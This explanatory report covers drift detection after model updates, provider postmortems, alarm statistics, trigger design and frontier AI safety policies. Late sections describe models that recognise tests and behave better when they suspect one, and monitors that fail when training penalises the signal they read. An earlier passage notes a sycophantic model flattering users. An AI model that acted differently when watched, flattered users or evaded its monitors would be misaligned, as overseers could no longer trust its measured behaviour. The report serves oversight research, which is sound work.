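The weakness of this approach is that it needs a lot of text. Dima and colleagues mixed the output of two models to imitate a partial update. With 22,000 texts in each sample, they could detect a change in the mix of about 5 percentage points but not 1 point. The perplexity gap between the two pure models was 0.365, so replacing 1 per cent of the texts creates a gap of about 0.004. At this sample size, the test can only detect gaps of about 0.013 or more. Detecting the 1 per cent change would take roughly 280,000 texts in each sample.

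### Fixed requests and the drift statistic

A developer who cares about particular behaviour can keep a regression set, a fixed collection of requests to repeat after every update. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple drift statistic, the share of requests whose outcome differs between two versions:

D = (requests with a different outcome) / (all requests).

An outcome here is a category, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. Suppose each version declines 100 of the same 1,000 requests, but they have only 40 refusals in common. The refusal rate is unchanged, but 60 requests have changed from refusal to answer and 60 from answer to refusal. That makes 120 changed outcomes, so D is 12 per cent.

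D doesn't show whether the changes are good or bad, and Abbas and colleagues treat a value above zero as a reason to inspect the affected requests. D misses any change within a category. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o, for example, could have had a D of zero, because it still answered the same requests, only with more flattery. D also doesn't cover kinds of request outside the set.

Chen and colleagues used a more detailed method that compares individual answers. The June version of GPT-3.5 answered 27 per cent of opinion-survey questions differently from the March version. Repeating the survey on the same version also changed some answers, 2.8 per cent for the March version and 7.0 per cent for the June one. A developer needs such repeat runs to distinguish drift from random variation.

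To find out whether behaviour has got worse, the developer must score the changed answers. Suppose that on 1,000 questions, 30 answers go from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. Accuracy has fallen by 2 percentage points, a drop that could easily have been chance if the two versions had answered separate sets of questions. But if the versions were equally good, the 40 changes should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. Using the same questions for both versions therefore makes a small decline much easier to detect.

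### Faults that internal tests missed

A provider has far better access than any outside auditor but can still miss a real decline. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three overlapping faults in the systems that serve its Claude models:

- From 5 August, the software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8 per cent of the model's requests. A routine change on 29 August in how the company spread requests among servers made it worse, and the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August.
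- From 25 August, a configuration error sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some users who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
- A code change in late August exposed a compiler fault that sometimes excluded the likeliest token from the model's choices.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and deployed the first fix for the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.

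Anthropic says that its evaluations were too noisy and missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the faults caused different symptoms on different platforms. Averaging over all requests hides such faults too. If misrouting lowered accuracy by 10 points, a fault affecting 0.8 per cent of requests would lower the overall score by 0.08 points, and one affecting 16 per cent by 1.6 points. Either drop would be hard to detect with a test of 1,000 questions, which has a standard error of about 1.3 points when the model gets 80 per cent right.

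The misrouting would also have been hard to detect with the outside methods. At a rate of 0.8 per cent, a daily check of 15 requests would have only an 11 per cent chance of including at least one misrouted request. At 16 per cent, the average log probabilities would shift by only about a sixth of the difference between a faulty answer and a normal one. Routing was also "sticky", so a user who reached a faulty server was likely to return to it. Some customers were therefore affected much more than the averages suggest, and a monitor using one account might have detected nothing.

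Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters, developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. But a similar problem later occurred in Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a month of complaints to three changes. In March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. Later that month, a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. In April, a new line in the system prompt limited the length of answers.

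None of these changes affected the API, so monitoring it would not have detected them. Internal tests also failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported. The new system prompt had passed several weeks of testing, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3 per cent drop. The bug with idle sessions was hard to find partly because an unrelated change hid it in most of the sessions that staff ran. A useful test must therefore cover the product that customers use, including long and interrupted sessions.

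*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's team found no single large problem behind complaints about its programming tool Codex. The team attributed the complaints to several smaller faults and to gradual shifts in behaviour, some of them encouraged by new features.

### When the users change instead

Complaints can also increase while the model stays the same. One explanation in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* is that people notice more of a model's limitations as they use it more.

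Changes in traffic can similarly distort the results of automatic monitors. Suppose a model gives bad answers to 2 per cent of programming questions and 6 per cent of medical ones. If medical questions grow from 10 to 50 per cent of the traffic, the overall rate of bad answers rises from 2.4 to 4.0 per cent, although the model is no worse at either subject. A developer can avoid this false alarm by tracking each subject separately or by calculating what the overall rate would be with the old mix of subjects. Neither correction works if the questions within a subject become harder.

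Fixed prompts avoid most of this problem because they do not depend on what users ask. Traffic can still affect the results, since other requests in the same batch can disturb the log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues also suggest that some providers might switch to smaller models at busy times, in which case heavy traffic would cause a real change in the system.

A developer who has kept the previous version can tell the two explanations apart more directly by running a sample of recent requests through both versions. If both do badly, the requests have probably changed. If only the new version does badly, the update is the likelier cause. Outside auditors can do this only while the provider still offers the old version, and they have to trust that the provider hasn't changed it.

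## From a signal to a trigger for oversight

When a developer finds that an update has made a model worse, someone still has to decide whether to withdraw it. If no one has agreed on a response in advance, the people who receive the alarm must weigh an expensive interruption against an uncertain danger, often close to a release date. A trigger sets the response beforehand by tying a measured signal to an action that named people must take.

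### What a trigger has to specify

A complete trigger has six parts. For a fine-tuning run watched by the seven-trait monitor, they might be:

1. Signal: the misalignment rate that the monitor predicts from the model's activations.
2. Threshold: a prediction above 6 per cent.
3. Schedule: one reading every ten training steps.
4. Action: block the release of the checkpoint and give it a full behavioural test.
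5. People: the training software blocks the release, and a named engineer or deputy runs the test within a day.
6. Clearance: the engineer lifts the block if no more than 10 of 300 answers are misaligned. A model with a true rate of 6 per cent would pass such a test less than 5 per cent of the time.

Clearance is easy to leave out. The K2-Horizon team's rollback rule for loss spikes, for example, set no limit on retries.

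Barez and colleagues describe a similar procedure as a loop. The developer first sets an acceptable range for a quantity and decides how to respond to a breach, then monitors the quantity at each checkpoint. After a breach, the developer intervenes, for example by changing the data or rolling back to an earlier checkpoint. The developer then tests the model again and checks that the unwanted ability does not return with further training. Barez and colleagues found no published system that runs the whole loop at scale.

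The new test should cover more than the original fault, because a repair can have side effects. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which deleting some people's personal information from the training data could make a model memorise more of the information that remained. Xie points out that a detector's old calibration may no longer hold after a real change, so the developer may also have to recalibrate the detector before relying on its next reading.

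### Time to act

An early-warning signal gives a developer time to prevent a shift only if

lead time > measurement interval + response time.

The measurement interval counts in full because the signal may start to move just after a reading, and nobody will see the change until the next one. If the rule requires two high readings in a row, the interval counts twice. The response time covers calculating the signal, alerting the person in charge, deciding and acting.

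Howe's alarm for induction heads, for example, fired a median of 975 steps before small models could copy repeated text. If a larger run had the same lead and took 10 seconds per step, the developer would have 2 hours 42 minutes of warning. Suppose the software takes a reading every 250 steps (42 minutes), calculating the signal takes half an hour, and an engineer needs an hour to decide. The developer would then act within 2 hours 12 minutes, with half an hour to spare. With a reading every 500 steps, the total could reach 2 hours 53 minutes, which is too late. Letting the software pause the run automatically would remove the hour's wait for the engineer's decision.

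The median lead time is also too long to plan around, because half the runs had a shorter one. A developer should use a lead time that nearly all past runs exceeded.

The seven-trait monitor does not meet this condition because its median lead time was zero. It can still be useful, because a misaligned checkpoint does little harm while nobody is using it, so the developer only has to detect the problem before release. The condition matters most when harm can start immediately, for example when a model in training can already act on real computer systems.

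### How often an alarm is right

In the main test by Nghiem and colleagues, the monitor caught 98.2 per cent of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0 per cent of safe ones. With nearly half the checkpoints dangerous, 213 of its 218 alarms were right. The rarer dangerous checkpoints are, the more of the alarms will be false. The table shows what to expect from 10,000 checkpoints with the same error rates:

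| Share of checkpoints that are dangerous | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 982 | 180 | 85 per cent |
| 1 in 100 | 98 | 198 | 33 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 200 | Under 5 per cent |

Calculating with odds gives the same result. An alarm is 49 times as likely at a dangerous checkpoint as at a safe one (98.2 / 2.0), so it multiplies the odds of danger by 49. If the odds were 1 to 999 before the alarm, they are about 1 to 20 after it.

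The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from only five false alarms. Even if the checkpoints were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.65 to 4.6 per cent. If one checkpoint in 1,000 is dangerous, the share of correct alarms could then be anywhere from 2 to 13 per cent.

A developer deciding whether to stop a run also needs to know what share of safe runs set off the alarm at least once. None of the 12 safe runs in the test did, but with so few runs, the true rate could be as high as 22 per cent.

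### Weighing an alarm against its cost

Let p be the probability of danger after an alarm, L the loss that acting would avert if the danger is real, and C the cost of acting. The developer pays C whether or not the danger is real and averts a loss of pL on average. Acting is therefore worthwhile when

pL > C, or equivalently p > C/L.

If stopping a run costs $1 million and averts a $10 million loss when the checkpoint is dangerous, the developer should stop only if the probability of danger is above 10 per cent. If one checkpoint in 10 is dangerous, an alarm raises that probability to 85 per cent, which justifies stopping. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, the probability after an alarm is still under 5 per cent, too low to justify stopping.

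The alarm can still justify a fuller test. Suppose such a test costs $10,000, catches 90 per cent of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly fails 5 per cent of safe ones. For 10,000 checkpoints, of which 10 are dangerous, the results would be:

| Policy | Stops | Cost of tests and stops | Loss averted | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at every alarm | 210 | $210 million | $98 million | −$111 million |
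| Test after every alarm, stop if the test fails | 19 | $21 million | $88 million | +$67 million |
| Test every checkpoint, stop if the test fails | 509 | $609 million | $90 million | −$519 million |

Using both stages misses one more dangerous checkpoint than stopping at every alarm, but avoids about 190 unnecessary stops. If a checkpoint fails the test, the probability that it is dangerous is 47 per cent, well above the 10 per cent needed to justify a stop.

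This calculation assumes that the monitor and the test make independent errors. If the same thing causes errors in both, the second result adds less information. Combining a monitor that reads activations with a test that scores written answers should help, because they use different evidence.

The fuller test also adds to the response time. If it takes two days and the danger could arise within hours, the developer needs a temporary measure, such as blocking the model's access to outside systems while the test runs.

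Some interruptions waste so little work that they don't need a second stage. In the short fine-tuning runs described earlier, going back one checkpoint lost only a few steps of training. Barez and colleagues describe a similar case in forecasting whether a model will memorise a particular text. A false alarm wastes a trial run that uses little compute, while a miss means training a full model that leaks the text, so the researchers who posed the problem preferred to minimise misses.

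When the potential loss is catastrophic, misses matter most. If L is $10 billion and stopping costs $1 million, a developer should stop whenever the probability of danger exceeds 0.01 per cent. A base rate of one in 1,000 is ten times that, so without a monitor the rule would require stopping at every checkpoint. If the monitor raises no alarm and really misses only 1.8 per cent of dangerous checkpoints, the probability falls to about 0.002 per cent and training can continue. But the same monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint on the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, so the absence of an alarm there would have been no evidence of safety.

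A monitor may also stop working without anyone noticing. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that, in its assessment of chemical and biological risk, the company disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap that it had not noticed earlier. A developer can guard against this by regularly testing whether a checkpoint known to be dangerous sets off the alarm. Running the full test on a random sample of checkpoints that did not set off the alarm would also help estimate how many dangerous checkpoints the monitor misses.

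### What triggers action now

Several companies and governments have rules that require a response to dangerous AI capabilities or incidents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" levels of capability. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" in its September 2025 version.

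The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI describes how developers can comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

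| Rules | Kind of trigger | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Capability result, elapsed time, material change | Thresholds for weapons, misalignment and automated research; a risk report every three to six months; an extra analysis for a significantly more capable or riskier model |
| OpenAI's framework | Capability result, material change | Safeguards before release at "High" and during development at "Critical"; a new assessment after a significant change in how a model is deployed |
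| Google DeepMind's framework | Capability result | A response plan when an early-warning test reaches its alert threshold |
| EU code | Capability result, compute, elapsed time, material change, incident | Risk tiers based on capability; lighter tests at points the developer chooses; updated reports; incident reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| SB 53 | Compute, elapsed time, material change, incident | Applies above 10²⁶ training operations; a yearly review of the developer's framework; a report for each new or substantially modified model; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
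| RAISE Act | Incident | Reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| SB 315 | Elapsed time | An independent audit every year from 2028 |

None of these provisions relies on a training-dynamics signal, such as a change in curvature, the local learning coefficient or a persona direction. The EU code allows developers to use one, because those who sign it choose the points during development at which they run lighter tests. The code's examples of such points include elapsed time, training compute and stages of development, and a developer could also run the tests whenever a training-dynamics signal sets off an internal alarm.

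Anthropic's policy sets a capability threshold at the point where AI can automate or greatly accelerate research. After reaching it, the company plans to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for problems, including training processes or data that conflict with its published principles for its models. But nothing found in the logs would itself require a stop.

Google DeepMind's alert threshold is the clearest attempt to build in lead time. The company sets it below the dangerous level, so that a test should trigger an alert before a model reaches that level. This works only if capabilities rise by less than the gap between the two levels from one round of tests to the next.

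Anthropic's reporting schedule can leave long gaps. A risk report covers models as of a cutoff date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may follow six months later. A model that the company starts using internally just after the cutoff might therefore not appear in a regular report for seven months. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, but it may determine this long after the model changed.

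Anthropic's policy is clearer about who decides than about what counts as crossing a threshold. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about development or deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. But the company says it cannot yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

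### A threshold met by expectation

In November 2026, Anthropic determined that it had met one of its own thresholds, which concerns AI that automates research. Companies meet this threshold if their models can replace all of their research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if they "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as before. In the second case, automation must also plausibly account for much of the acceleration, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

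Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, better algorithms and more computing power normally produce a ninefold gain per year. At double the pace, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) traced how Anthropic's position changed in its filings for its stock-market listing. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened in the past. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic had said that the model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain.

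METR, a non-profit evaluator, had access to a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If they had, the determination came almost four months late.

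Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the figures in the private report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) gives METR's estimate of how much AI was accelerating the company's research as about 1.9 times and potentially up to 3. With that much uncertainty, no measurement could settle whether the true figure was just above or below 2.

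The word "expect" in the policy is meant to provide lead time. As Zinner explains, by the time test results show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. A forecast can come earlier, but it is harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic withheld some of its forecasts from publication. The November filing does not identify the future models or give the amount of acceleration the company expects from them.

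It was also unclear what would happen next. The policy lists planned measures for this threshold, including ambitious security research, the development logs and systematic alignment tests, but no automatic pause. In its filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. If the policy had tied the threshold to a fixed action, the next step would have been clear before the threshold was met.

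### Why add internal signals

One argument for internal signals is that ordinary capability tests are becoming less informative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, says that models had reached the top of the scale on most of the company's tests of autonomy. Anthropic therefore based its judgement of the model's capability mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In a survey that small, if 2 people think one model has crossed a threshold and 4 think the next one has, the difference could easily be chance.

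Internal signals are also available much more often. A company that publishes risk reports every few months could take a reading at every checkpoint, which matters because fine-tuning can make a model misaligned within a few dozen steps. The readings can also require far fewer resources than a full test. Nghiem and colleagues say that most of the resources their monitor needs go into the initial calibration, which a developer can reuse for many later runs.

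The policy states that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that call for less demanding steps. An internal alarm that triggers a behavioural test would fit that description.

The main argument against relying on such signals is the lack of forecasts. Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all demonstrations of internal changes leading to changes in behaviour are retrospective, and that early-warning signals need prospective tests before they can count as reliable.

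Two studies are partial exceptions. Howe chose a rule for induction heads and then tested it on new runs, and Nghiem and colleagues tested their monitor on datasets they had not used to calibrate it. Both studies used fairly small models and looked for a change the researchers already knew about.

Weak evidence can still justify a cheap action, though. If each false alarm costs $10,000 for an extra test, a developer can tolerate far more of them than if each one stops a large training run. The developer can also collect the missing evidence by running the monitor without acting on its alarms, and recording each alarm before anyone knows the outcome. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of safe runs set off the alarm, the developer would need about 300 safe runs, none of which set it off. That number is feasible for small fine-tuning jobs but far too high for pretraining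 a large model.

### Models that recognise tests

Both stages of a trigger become less reliable if the model can tell when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Such a model might behave well during the test and badly afterwards.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the evidence for Claude Mythos 5.2. For each transcript from an automated audit, an investigator with interpretability tools looked for signs inside the model that it thought it was being tested. A judge model then scored whether that awareness shaped a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. cheema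 also found the system card's wording too confusing to establish how common the awareness is.

The size of the effect can determine whether a model passes a test. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers 10 per cent of the time when it does not suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 43 per cent of cases, the measured rate is 5.7 per cent, which is below a threshold of 6 per cent, so the model passes. If awareness has no effect on its answers, the measured rate is 10 per cent and the model fails.

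Nghiem and colleagues read activations partly because a model's written answers may reflect that it is being tested, and their prompts do not mention the traits the monitor measures. This may reduce the problem but does not remove it, because recognising a test may also change the activations. A developer could estimate the effect by giving the model the same task with and without clues that it is a test and comparing the results. If the model misbehaves more often without the clues, the developer should lower the threshold accordingly.

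### Training against the alarm

A monitor may stop working if developers also use it to shape the model. If training penalises every movement along a persona direction, the model might learn to avoid the bad trait, or it might express it through activity that the direction does not measure. The monitor would raise no alarm in either case. This is a realistic concern, because when researchers restrained known features during fine-tuning in the BLOCK-EM experiment, misalignment returned when training continued.

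Barez and colleagues describe how a developer can also steer a model along a persona direction during training to limit how much of the corresponding trait it acquires. A developer who uses the same direction for both monitoring and prevention loses an independent check.

Repeatedly restarting training can have a similar effect even if the monitor's score never enters the training objective. Suppose a faulty recipe produces a dangerous model 90 per cent of the time, and the developer restarts it with a new random seed until the seven-trait monitor raises no alarm. Although the monitor misses only 1.8 per cent of dangerous models, the model that finally passes has a 14 per cent chance of being dangerous. If the recipe produces a dangerous model 99 per cent of the time, that chance rises to 65 per cent, because so few of the models it produces are safe.

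The developer should therefore find and correct the cause of an alarm before trying again, and limit the number of retries. A second monitor that nobody uses to train or select models also helps, but it too will gradually lose its independence if the developer keeps adjusting the training recipe in response to its results.

### Step changes and slow growth

A trigger based on tests can also fail if the ability improves too much between tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

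Mowshowitz raises the same concern about the company's tests for biological weapons. Teams of experts worked on difficult biological problems with the help of Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing their work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept making errors of judgement. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model had not crossed its higher threshold for biology, but doubts that this method would detect a step change in advance. If someone found a way around the remaining weaknesses, a model that had seemed safely limited would suddenly become much more useful.

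Mowshowitz also asked what higher number would have crossed the threshold. Without a number fixed beforehand, a developer can describe each new result as a modest improvement on the last. But a fixed number would not solve the problem of sudden jumps, because even finer tests, like the stage scores on a cyber range, can miss a skill that appears all at once. Some safeguards therefore have to be in place before any test shows a need for them.

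Other dangers grow gradually, and a detector designed for abrupt shifts may miss them. Suppose the share of harmful answers starts at 1 per cent and rises by a tenth with every monthly update, reaching 3.1 per cent after a year. A developer who tests each version on 1,000 prompts and compares it with the previous month's version will probably never see a significant change, because the first rise is only 0.1 percentage points and the standard error is more than four times as large. Comparing the latest version with the original would show a rise of 2.1 points, more than three standard errors.

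A developer therefore needs a limit on the level of risk as well as an alarm for sudden changes, and should keep at least one old version of the model as a fixed baseline. Scheduled reviews also help, because they take place even if no alarm has fired.
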